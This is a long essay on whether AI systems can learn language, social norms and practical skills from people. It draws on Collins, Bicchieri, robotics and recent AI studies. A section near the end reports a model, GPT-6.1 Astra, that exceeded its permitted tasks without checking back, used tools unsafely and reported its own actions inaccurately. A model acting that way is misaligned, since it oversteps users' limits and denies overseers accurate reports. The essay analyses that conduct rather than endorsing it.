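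In Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger challenged Collins to explain how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins admitted that he had not shown quite as much about the irrelevance of the body as he had thought. But he said the body Selinger's argument required was still "a vestigial thing", and that researchers would do better to study whether and how the ability to be socialised declines as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus thought each of them had a point, but that Collins still overlooked how much full understanding depends on bodily engagement.

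Language models have since met part of Selinger's challenge. They write fluently, and they learned to do so roughly as Collins's account allows, from the words of people who have bodies. *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise* argues from neuroscience and psychology that competent speakers draw on bodily experience even when they talk about practices they have never taken part in. Someone who has never folded dough, for example, has probably squeezed wet clay. A language model has no such experience. Either it is less competent with the words than it seems, or it can do in another way what people do by drawing on bodily experience. Research on human brains alone can't tell us which.

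### Madeleine

Lenat thought a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985 was a decisive counterexample to Dreyfus. The woman, whom Sacks called Madeleine, had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille. Other people read books to her and talked with her, and she became a fluent speaker with plenty of common sense. Lenat argued that because she had managed this with so little use of her body, a computer could manage it without one.

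Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She was an expert at dealing with people and had physical and emotional feelings. Her body had an inside and an outside and could be moved around in the world. She could therefore empathise with others and share, to some extent, the way they experienced their surroundings. Sacks had written that her imagination was full of "the images of others, images conveyed by language". Dreyfus concluded that it begs the question to assume that her body and imagination played no part in what she learned from books.

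Collins agreed with Lenat at first, but in *Interactional Imogen* he called this "over-hasty". He reconsidered because of a thought experiment about learning the language of imaginary aliens. In retrospect, he saw that cats and dogs, which grow up among people and never learn to talk, were also evidence against Lenat's view. Chimpanzees that people have raised and tried to teach have done only a little better. These animals have company, and their senses and limbs work better than Madeleine's, so Collins concludes that they lack the right kind of brain. The human brain evolved together with upright walking, thumbs, cooked food and elaborate speech. Unlike a computer, Madeleine inherited such a brain, even though her own body was unusual.

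He therefore distinguishes three senses of "body". The *individual body* is a particular person's body, with its own abilities. The *species body* is the typical form of a species, which shaped the evolution of its brain and, among humans, its languages. The *generalised body* is the set of basic capacities that humans share with many animals, such as a sense of up and down, front and back, movement and gravity, and perhaps of bonding with others. Madeleine had an unusual individual body but an ordinary species body and a generalised body, whereas a computer without robotic parts has none of the three.

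Collins still doubts that a learner needs a generalised body. He says that those who think it does have never specified how many senses a learner could lose before it had too few to support human intelligence. Adding equipment might not satisfy them either. An engineer can fit a computer with a device that detects gravity, but some would deny that a sensor is a sense, and others would insist on consciousness or living tissue.

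The comparison with pets is weaker than it seems when applied to machines. People evolved the ability to learn language, but there may be other ways to acquire it. Collins allowed for this in 2020, when he wrote that deep learning showed promise but was "not there yet". Language models have since learned far more language than cats or chimpanzees can, without having the body of any species, although they learned from text that only a species like ours could have produced.

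Madeleine is also a poor stand-in for a computer because she had carers. She needed help with the simplest tasks, so other people were constantly close to her, handling her, talking to her and finding out what she wanted. She depended on them and presumably cared a good deal about their tone of voice. She couldn't see and her disability left her little power to act, but she still had bodily needs and a place among people, perhaps more so than many people who can walk.

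### Imogen

Collins's own test case, Interactional Imogen, concerns race rather than disability. Imogen is an idealised version of Rachel Dolezal, a white woman who presented herself as black and led the Spokane, Washington, branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, until her deception came out in about 2015. Imogen, by contrast, says openly that she is white. She spends years in a black community and becomes its political representative.

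Collins claims that, given enough time and ability, Imogen could represent black culture as authentically as someone born into it. He reasons that all human groups have brains similar enough to learn one another's languages, and that learning a group's language conveys an understanding of its way of life. He says this makes the world "epistemologically safe" for people such as novelists, anthropologists and coaches who have not played their sport at the top level. The argument does not make Imogen's position easy or politically acceptable. He counts Madeleine as a similar case because she is disabled but can speak for the able-bodied, and himself as another because he has passed for a physicist.

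The claim about Imogen is more contentious than the one about Madeleine. Imogen wants to understand, among other things, how other people treat members of the group, and she has not grown up with that treatment. Collins must hold that she can learn what it is like from those who have. He accepts that talk sometimes fails to convey an experience. Soldiers often say that nobody who had been at the front would go to war again, yet young people volunteer. Collins suggests that veterans are reluctant to describe the worst of it to outsiders, so the language from which others could learn the horror of war hardly exists. In other cases the language exists but outsiders have no access to it, as with criminal gangs and the very rich, who have nothing to gain from letting anyone in.

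Two limits on learning from what people say affect a machine more severely than a person. People put less into words about pain, fear and embarrassment than about football, and they decide whether a machine may listen when they do talk about these feelings.

The test cases differ in what the learner has:

| Learner | Senses | Power to act | Bodily needs | Place among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
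| Helen Keller | Touch, taste and smell | Full | Yes | Daughter and pupil |
| Madeleine | All except sight | Speech, but little movement | Yes | A person in the care of others |
| Interactional Imogen | All | Full | Yes | A newcomer whom the group accepts |
| A family cat | All | Full, but without speech | Yes | Pet |
| A model trained only on text | None | Writing | None | Unsettled |
| The kitchen robot | Sight and hearing | Arms, movement and speech | Only power and repairs | Up to the cooks |

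The achievements of the humans in the table show that a learner can manage without sight, hearing or the use of its hands. But all of these people have bodily needs and a place among other people, so their cases can't show how much lacking either would limit a learner. The cat has something in every column but learns no language, so having some of each isn't enough to learn one.

### What speakers leave out because everyone can see it

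Sight is the only sense that detects colour, but a person blind from birth can still learn from conversation that snow is white and that people turn red when they are embarrassed. Words cannot give that person the experience of seeing colour, however. In a 1982 thought experiment, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. Many people think that she would still learn something when she first saw red.

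The other, more ordinary kind of loss arises because sighted speakers seldom mention what their listeners can see. A recipe may describe the colour of a good crust, because readers need to know when to open the oven, but cooks have little reason to write down the colour of the food-waste bin in their own kitchen. This is the relational tacit knowledge described earlier, which goes unspoken only because no one needs to say it. A learner that knows the world from text will tend to have gaps where writers could rely on readers to see something for themselves, such as the distance people keep from one another.

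Pictures can fill many of these gaps, and the images that Claude Opus 5 was trained on must include a great many people standing at ordinary distances from one another. But photographs have no sound, and they do not show who stepped back a moment later.

In his earlier papers, Collins required only that a machine be able to join in conversation, but he has since given the senses a larger role. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) speculates that models might one day understand speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire an equivalent of primary socialisation, the early learning that children do in the family. He still does not require them to have a human body.

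It is doubtful that the equivalent would be complete in the case of food. Collins says that children learn the difference between clean and dirty at home, among other things. A machine with a camera and a microphone could observe thousands of parents saying "don't eat that, it's been on the floor", and learn to predict what they would object to and to say the same itself. A child learns the difference by having a biscuit she wants taken out of her hand. The machine can learn the whole norm if it is only a matter of which things people call dirty, but if the norm also includes a readiness to feel disgust, the machine has learned only to describe it.

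### Robots with faces

Roboticists have tried to give machines both a body and a place among people. In the 1990s Rodney Brooks revived Turing's abandoned plan with Cog, a robot with a head, torso, arms, hands, cameras and microphones, and a "brain" in separate computers. Many people helped train it to reach for objects and play with toys. Proudfoot notes that, as a result, Cog's engineers often had little idea what was going on inside it, as Turing had expected would happen to a learning machine's teacher.

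Kismet, built by Cynthia Breazeal, was a robot head with the exaggerated features of a cartoon child and a babbling voice. Breazeal designed it to bring out nurturing responses, and people did use baby talk, mirror its expressions and apologise for disturbing it. Kismet had no arms and needed no food, but visitors treated it like a person while they were with it. They might not have done so with a plain computer, even one with better software.

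The robot toddler Diego-san could smile as well as reach. Its makers had found that a four-month-old baby times his smiles so that his mother smiles as long as possible while he smiles as little as possible. When they programmed this timing into the robot, observers reacted in the same way. People therefore respond to the timing even when it comes from a machine, but this is not evidence that Diego-san learned from them, because the programmers supplied the pattern.

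Proudfoot argues that Kismet did not really smile. A chimpanzee that bares its teeth makes nearly the same shape as a smiling human, but it is doing something else, and a patient who stretches his lips for the dentist is not smiling either. The rest of the smiler's behaviour makes the shape a smile. A smile belongs to a flow of changing expressions and comes in some situations but not others, as when we meet a friend rather than an enemy. It is also always a smile of some sort, and only the person's further actions make it welcoming rather than cynical. Kismet's movements were jerky, and although its makers spoke of a "contented smile", it did none of the other things that contented people do, such as settling back in a chair with a sigh after finishing a job.

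The best reply comes from Proudfoot's own description of babies. Infants first smile spontaneously, without understanding their smiles or meaning anything by them. Adults take these smiles as signs of happiness and smile back, and so the infant gradually learns to smile in the full sense. If a baby's meaningless expression can become a real smile because people respond to it as one, it seems unfair to dismiss Kismet for being at the start of that process.

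This reply shows that a robot need not meet all of Proudfoot's conditions on its first day, but not that Kismet was on the way to meeting them. A baby's smiles soon come to depend on who is there and what has just happened, and Proudfoot found no such dependence in Kismet. Evidence of progress in a robot would be a change over time, such as starting to smile at the cooks who talk to it and no longer smiling at one who had just burned himself. Proudfoot sees no reason to believe that a machine could never smile. She thinks only that the claim to have built one that does was premature.

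Her conditions mostly concern behaviour, but she also mentions that Kismet was not happy when it "smiled", and Breazeal agreed that its emotions were quite different from a person's. No amount of well-timed behaviour will satisfy someone who thinks a smile has to express a feeling. To work alongside the robot, the cooks only need its smile to go with goodwill, so that it doesn't smile at Ana and then clear away the dough she was resting.

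It is unclear whether cooks would rely on a robot that worked alongside them. In a footnote to *Interactional Imogen*, Collins suggests that AI may need a fourth type of body, one that can give rise to trust, because he sees no way at present to make something that isn't alive worthy of it. He does not explain why there, but one possibility is that people trust colleagues partly because a colleague who lets them down has something to lose, such as a job or the company of friends. People also trust things with nothing to lose, such as oven thermostats, once these have worked for long enough, and a robot could earn that sort of trust from its record. The cooks might then depend on it every day without feeling that it owed them anything, and correct it only when it got in their way.

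## Learning social norms from people

If cooks correct a kitchen robot only when it gets in their way, it has to infer most of the kitchen's norms itself. Those norms depend partly on how the cooks behave and partly on what they expect from one another, which is harder to observe.

### What makes a rule a social norm

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by people's preferences and expectations. In her account, people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe that enough others in the group follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). The others may also be ready to punish anyone who doesn't.

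A kitchen might have a rule that nobody takes a second helping of the staff meal until the last cook has eaten. Ana is hungry and wants more straight away, but she waits because she has seen her colleagues wait and thinks they would mind if she didn't. If half of them began helping themselves early, she would probably stop waiting too, even if she still thought it was rude. People differ in how many others have to follow a rule before they feel bound by it, so another cook might keep waiting for a week longer.

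Without the rule, each cook does best by taking more food at once, whatever the others do, so they end up in a scramble they all like less than an orderly meal. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the game, because once the cooks expect one another to wait, each prefers to wait. There are then two stable outcomes, everybody waiting and everybody grabbing. The food and the table don't determine which one the cooks have settled into, so a newcomer can find out only from the people.

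A habit, such as brushing one's teeth in the morning, does not depend on what other people do, whereas a convention does. Following a convention requires no sacrifice, because someone who uses the same sign language as everybody else benefits from it. When a cook calls "behind", the word is a convention, since shouting something else would confuse people, but taking the trouble to call out when in a hurry is a norm. A law comes from someone with the authority to make and repeal it, and the threat of a fine may be reason enough to obey it whatever other people do. The restaurant's owner can change the written rule on hand-washing immediately, but a notice telling the cooks to help themselves might not lead them to take second helpings.

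A norm can shape behaviour even when nobody performs the act it requires. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik, a people of Uganda, hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch. A machine that logged their actions would have recorded no sharing and might have inferred that they had no norm of sharing, although that norm was why they hunted alone.

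### Predicting, keeping, discovering and upholding

Normativity researchers study how agents represent, follow and enforce norms, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. For machines, it also matters whether the learner has read about a norm or has to discover it.

Some kitchens have a rule against touching another cook's station. A robot in such a kitchen predicts the norm if it can say how the cooks would react to someone who moved a cook's knives. It follows the norm if it leaves the knives alone, even when moving them would let it finish sooner. It discovers the norm if it comes from a kitchen where everybody shares stations and finds out that this one is different. It upholds the norm if it objects when a delivery driver puts a crate on a cook's cutting board.

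People often have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a sociologist may predict a gang's norms without following any of them, and a child may follow a household rule without being able to state it.

### What a rebuke is worth

A machine needs people most when it is discovering norms, and a small calculation with made-up figures shows which of their actions help it most. Suppose a robot starts with a 10% probability that the kitchen it works in has a norm against touching other cooks' stations. If the norm exists, someone who touches another cook's station has a 60% chance of being rebuked. If it doesn't, the chance is 5%, because people occasionally snap at each other for no reason. The robot also sees cooks leave one another's stations alone, which they do with 90% probability if the norm exists and 70% if it doesn't, out of habit.

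Bayes' rule gives the revised belief:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, given the norm) / P(observation, given no norm).

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A rebuke multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.05, or 12, and a compliant act multiplies them by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29.

| What the robot has seen | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the norm is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
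| One breach and a rebuke | 12 | about 57% |
| Two breaches, each with a rebuke | 144 | about 94% |
| Five compliant acts | about 3.5 | about 28% |
| One breach that nobody rebukes | about 0.42 | about 4% |

One rebuke is about as strong evidence of a norm as ten compliant acts. People seldom rebuke each other without a reason, but they would do most of the compliant acts out of habit even if there were no norm.

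Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent, meaning that once we know whether the norm is in force, one observation doesn't help us predict the next. This assumption is often false. If both rebukes come from Ana, who alone objects to people touching her things, the second adds little to the first. If the second rebuke was certain to follow the first, the robot's belief should stay at 57%.

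A rebuke's value as evidence also depends on the group. In a very polite kitchen, where a breach would draw a rebuke with probability 0.1 if the norm existed, a single rebuke would raise the robot's belief in the norm only to about 18%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research showing that some norms involve no sanctions. Compliance, however, is strong evidence when it requires people to give something up. Hungry cooks would seldom wait for a second helping just out of habit. If they waited with probability 0.9 under a norm and only 0.2 without one, seeing two cooks wait would raise the robot's belief from 10% to about 69%, and seeing five wait would raise it above 99%.

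A robot can learn a norm from a rebuke only when someone breaks the norm. A robot that only watches people must wait for one of them to make a mistake, but one that works with them in a kitchen will make many mistakes of its own and can see how people react. Even then, if someone shouts "oi!" when the robot touches a knife, it has to guess whether it was wrong to touch the knife at all, to touch it with a wet gripper, or to stand in the way.

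### Norms learned from text

An AI system may have learned many norms before it interacts with anyone. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) created 555 scenarios by combining 37 behaviours, such as laughing, whistling and reading, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. Each of 555 people in the United States rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and language models estimated the average rating for each scenario.

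GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average by a mean of 0.68 points, which was closer than any of the 555 people came. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 99.5% of the people, GPT-5 closer than 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 98.0%. The people could give only whole numbers, but rounding the models' estimates to whole numbers made little difference.

The people, however, gave their own ratings rather than estimates of the average, so anyone with unusual opinions did badly even if they knew what others thought. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a person's own rating is largely an estimate of a shared standard. That is sometimes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A fairer comparison would ask people and models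 the same question.

We can learn more from the models' mistakes than from their rank. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people's average rating was 6.43. People were presumably thinking of hymns and scripture, while the model may have assumed the person was reading a novel. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema as much less acceptable than people did, perhaps because they did not account for it being the considerate way to talk there. The models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60.

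Strimling and colleagues suggest that fully understanding such cases may need experience as well as text. That would fit the idea that writers leave out what everyone present can see. But some of the gaps closed without any such experience. GPT-4.5's largest error was rating waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low. GPT-5, released a few months later, rated it only 1.13 points too high. The models' success may not come from text alone, because commercial models also go through post-training, where human raters could teach them something about what people find appropriate.

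The study is good evidence that models can predict widely shared American norms. It doesn't test whether they can discover norms, since people have written a great deal about how to behave on buses and in churches. A model would still have to learn local norms, such as whether the cooks in a particular kitchen share their stations.

### Norms learned by watching people

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from conduct rather than text. The researchers recorded people playing a version of the video game Overcooked. Each player made onion soup in one half of a kitchen. The cook in the other half had to walk further for onions and asked for help. Giving away an onion helped that cook but took time the player could have spent on soup. The players did not know that the other cook was a program.

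The 110 players who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup in the first round, and the 190 who identified as white shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then trained an agent on each group's play by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. The agent trained on the Latino players' games put a higher value on the other cook having an onion, and it remained the more generous of the two in six new kitchen layouts.

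The agent was also more generous in a second task, which involved money instead of cooking. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its money or give one unit to another agent that had less. But Oliveira and colleagues had matched the two tasks by hand, in effect telling the agent that "the other cook has an onion" and "the other agent has money" were the same kind of thing. The agent therefore didn't have to recognize the similarity itself, which is a large part of applying a value to a new case.

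It is doubtful that the agents learned a norm. The difference between the groups was less than half a standard deviation, so many white players shared more than many Latino players. An agent that expected every individual to match the group average would often be wrong. The study also measured only behaviour, while Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires beliefs about what others do and expect. One result does suggest that helping was conditional. Players whom the program helped in the second round shared far more in the third than in the first, while the rest hardly changed. Oliveira and colleagues did not use this result when they trained their agents, and concentrated on the difference between the groups.

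In an article from the University of Washington (2025), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, a co-author of the study, says that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught.'" The agents learned their values from recordings, and no player responded to what the agents did.

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people played live against trained agents. One player controls a car and the other a pedestrian at the same crossing. Each starts with 50 points, loses some with every change of speed, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision leaves the car with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. Ninety-six adults played 3,456 rounds with one another.

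By comparing good rounds with bad ones, Yang and colleagues arrived at three principles:

- The outcome should become predictable early. They measured this by entropy, *h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the *p* terms are the probabilities of the car going first, the pedestrian going first and a collision. Entropy is about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely and about 0.57 when one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each.
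- One player should press ahead while the other gives way.
- The player with the better starting position or speed should usually be the one to go first.

The team put these principles into language models' prompts. The models were too slow to play live, so the team trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In games against people, the network based on the three principles earned nearly four times the joint score of one based only on a description of the game, and 43% more than two people playing each other. Simply telling the language models to avoid collisions made them too timid.

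The human benchmark may be low, because Yang and colleagues paid the original players by rank, which gave them little reason to care about a partner's score. Giving way at a crossing is also closer to a convention than to a norm in Bicchieri's sense, since neither side wants a crash.

More importantly, the researchers discovered the principles, and the models only applied them. Networks trained directly on recordings of people's games did worse. The one trained on only the best rounds did worse than those that had also seen bad rounds, probably because it had never seen anyone recover from a poor start. A robot that had only watched a perfectly run kitchen might have the same trouble.

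Neither of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to have a person rebuke a machine and then check whether it had learned the norm.

### Punishment among artificial agents

Researchers have studied learning from sanctions in simulated worlds where agents punish one another. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) had agents forage for berries, some of which were poisonous but caused harm only later. An agent learning by trial and error has difficulty connecting an illness with something it ate long before. When other agents punished it for eating the poisonous berries, it learned more easily to avoid them.

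Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" prevented no illness, but agents learned faster and more reliably to obey taboos and to punish those who broke them. It also led to better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. This is likely because more rules gave agents more breaches to notice and more punishments to learn from. If something similar holds in kitchens, a pointless rule about folding towels could help a new cook learn, before she breaks a more important one, that her colleagues enforce their rules.

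Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let every agent observe all the punishments in its group. Each agent learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, but the designers built in its motivation to punish as the group did. Social norms emerged in groups of these agents.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) used no sanctions in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their agents gather apples beside a river that gradually gets dirty, which slows the growth of new apples. A newcomer assumes that the others share some set of norms and infers which ones by watching what they do. One possible norm requires agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. An agent that stops gathering apples to clean the river acts against its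 immediate interest, and the newcomer can take this as a sign of a norm, much as the robot could when hungry cooks waited.

The agents act on what they infer because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave them a reason to. In simplified form, an agent's reward for an action is

R′ = R − Σ P(norm) × C(norm) × V(norm),

where R is what it gains for itself, P is its belief that a norm is in force, C is how much it minds breaking that norm, and V is 1 if the action breaks the norm and 0 if not. If the kitchen robot worked this way, had reached a belief of 57% after one rebuke and minded breaches at 10 points each, it would move Ana's knives only if that gained it more than 5.7 points.

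In practice the agents use simpler methods. Some keep every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold. Others draw a set of norms at random according to their beliefs, act on it for a while and draw again. Random drawing encourages exploration, but it would frustrate the cooks, because a robot that is 57% confident that a norm exists would act as if it didn't much of the time.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that their method needed orders of magnitude less experience than trial-and-error learning from sanctions. This is compatible with the calculation about rebukes because the learners differ. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents start with a language for stating possible rules and a model of how someone who obeys a rule would behave, so they can learn a good deal even from a compliant act. An agent that learns by trial and error has to build up its response to punishment from very little. However,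 Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents cannot discover a norm that the language they were given cannot express.

Norms also outlasted the agents that followed them. When experienced agents "died", the newcomers that replaced them learned the norms from the remaining agents. Groups with no settled norms could develop them, because each agent tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that those rules existed.

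### Conventions among language models

Language models can reach agreement with each other in a similar way. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a naming game in which two agents at a time each choose a name from a list and score if they choose the same one. The agents see a record of their earlier rounds, and eventually the whole population uses a single name.

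The winning name was often predictable. The population settled on M over Q in all 40 runs, and it also chose X over Y and Alice over Bob every time. Given the entire alphabet, agents preferred A before playing any rounds, and A became the convention. The split between F and J was 24 runs to 16. The paper counts this as a collective bias too, but 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time.

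These are conventions in the strict sense, since every agent gains by choosing what the others choose. The agents agreed because of their exchanges, but the preference for A over the other letters existed before any exchange, so it must have come from training. Robots that developed signals among themselves might therefore settle on signals favored by their training rather than ones that suited the cooks.

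Being alike also helps the agents, at least when they all have to do the same thing. In the crossing game they have to do different things, and Yang and colleagues found that identical agents did badly against each other unless they followed the principle about who has the advantage. Without it, they had no way to decide which of them should give way.

### Conformity and normativity

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that any machine has learned a norm, because a machine may conform to people's behaviour without treating the rule as binding. The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood hold that norms serve to make people accountable to one another. When Ana moves a colleague's knives, she owes him an apology, and he is entitled to be annoyed. GPT-4.5 estimated how people judge reading in church, but nobody could hold it accountable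 for breaking a norm there.

The usual reply is that we judge people by their conduct too. Ana's colleagues haven't inspected her preferences; they think she has learned the rule because she leaves their stations alone, apologises when she forgets and objects when others break it. Examining people's beliefs and preferences might not support the sceptic's case anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people's beliefs about honesty, usually acquired in childhood, often did not match their behaviour. It also notes that people pick up new norms fairly easily when they change jobs or marry. Even if Collins is right that models lack the moral foundation a family provides, that may matter less for kitchen rules than for honesty.

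I find the reply convincing only if "conduct" covers enough situations. People often keep a norm even when they are anonymous and could break it safely, so the evidence includes how a machine behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. It also includes what the machine does when keeping the norm interferes with its task.

Bicchieri's definition also implies that someone who follows a norm will tend to give it up when the expectations behind it disappear, because the preference for following it is conditional. Suppose the cooks decide, without announcing it, that waiting for the last person to eat is silly. Ana notices within a few days and stops waiting. A machine programmed never to serve second helpings early would keep refusing them, which would show that it had been following a fixed instruction and not the cooks' norm.

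Accountability also depends on how people regard the robot. If the cooks see it as equipment, they won't blame it for moving Ana's knives. On the view of Brennan and his co-authors, it would then have no part in the norm, even if it behaved perfectly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent case shows that a model can know a rule and still break it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

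Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

The limits a user sets are closer to instructions than to a social norm, because they apply regardless of what other assistants do. But users rarely list every limit, so they rely on an unwritten expectation that an assistant will ask before doing something they might not want, just as a head chef relies on a new cook to ask before throwing out yesterday's stock.

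The model had very likely learned this expectation. Models released more than a year earlier could predict how Americans judge hundreds of everyday acts, and any of them could explain why an assistant should ask first. The model may still have failed to recognise some situations in which it should ask. For example, a user who asks for a program to be repaired has not said whether the model may install new software, and the model could mistakenly assume that it may. That would be failing to apply the rule to a new case rather than disregarding it. This explains the inaccurate reports less convincingly, because describing its own actions accurately does not require a model to make subtle judgements about permission.

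Training may have pushed the model toward two conflicting behaviours. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had got better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. Asking for permission interrupts a task, so a reward for finishing could easily teach a model not to ask. Cursor's programming model had the opposite problem and asked too many questions, because its reward made asking a safe option. Both models could have known the norm perfectly well and still behaved as they did.

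The inaccurate reports matter for learning as well as for safety. Colleagues can correct a cook who admits using knives she should have left alone. If she denies it, nobody corrects her, and she loses the best evidence she could have had about what they expect.

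## Learning practical skills from people

Mistakes of skill often show without anyone pointing them out. A cook can't deny tearing the dough in front of her, though she could deny moving someone's knives. A learner may therefore get better at a task with nobody there to rebuke it. How much better depends on the task, because most practical skills combine parts that only people decide with parts that nobody does.

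### Balance and traffic

Collins uses cycling to distinguish two kinds of tacit knowledge. According to Chicago Reference's summary of his 2010 book, a cyclist needs somatic tacit knowledge to stay upright and collective tacit knowledge to ride in traffic. Balance depends on gravity and works the same way in any country, while riding in traffic also depends on other people, such as whether a driver who slows down means to give way.

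Traffic conventions vary from place to place and over time. Driverless taxis have carried passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities, so they at least act in accord with many of these conventions, whether or not they know them. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a blog post about the book, calls the conventions "unknowable to any entity but humans", which is too strong if it means that machines cannot cope with them.

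A teacher saves time for a robot learning to balance, but the robot might do without one if it could practise for long enough. Learning to deal with traffic requires people, because the learner has to learn about them.

### A laser that would not lase

Collins's best-known evidence that people learn skills through personal contact is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which traced how laboratories learned to build a new laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got above about half that. The equipment was cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at five in North America.

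Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. They succeeded after visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one. People told him of two occasions when help came from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and it failed both times. One group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to operate and gave up.

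In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained one cause of failure. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The circuit diagram was correct, but such diagrams don't give wire lengths, so people who had only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

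Unspoken knowledge was not the only obstacle, because some scientists also deliberately withheld information. They published enough to prove that they had built the laser but too little for anyone to copy it, or they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Even the successful builders did not always know what mattered, so contact with them could pass on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory shared equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But a third laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

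The study supports only a limited conclusion about machines. A model trained on the articles of 1970 would not have learned how long the wire should be, however capable it was. A model trained today could learn it, because Collins and others have since published it. Collins did not rule out that someone could build the laser from publications. He mentioned that one American laboratory was trying to follow a recent article with scale drawings and part numbers, although the laboratory had begun by phoning the article's authors.

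Origin is also a counterexample to any claim that a builder must learn from another builder, because it had no earlier builder to visit. Its physicists found the design by trial and error, while others told them that it could not work. Contact gave the later laboratories the result of that search, which they would otherwise have had to repeat, much as Turing described. A machine that can easily make thousands of attempts has less need of that help. Collins's interviews also cannot separate what visitors learned by looking, which a camera could record, from what they learned by asking.

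### Copying, and how small errors grow

The most direct way to teach a robot a skill is to have it copy a person.

1. A person steers the robot's arms through the task by remote control, many times over.
2. A computer records what the robot's cameras and joint sensors register at each moment, together with the movement the person makes next.
3. Training adjusts a neural network until it predicts the person's movement from the images and sensor readings.
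4. The robot then works alone. It makes the movement the network predicts, takes new images and repeats the process.

Supplying these recordings has become a job. The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering mechanical arms to pour the same cup of coffee. He checks for spills, pours the coffee back into the pot and starts again. His employer, Encord, charges robot companies up to $1,000 per hour for training data. The industry first paid people to film their chores with phones strapped to their foreheads, but these videos do not capture the force and grip a robot's hand needs.

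A robot that copies people well can still fail badly after a small error. For example, if every recording it learned from shows the coffee pot directly over the mug, and the robot stops a centimetre to the left, it has no example of what to do from there. Its next movement is then less accurate and takes it further off.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let no step cost more than 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses differently from the expert in the situations that the expert reaches. If J is the expected total cost, then

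J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra loss is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative here. A learner that is 99% accurate on the expert's path might make an early mistake and then keep making mistakes for the rest of the task.

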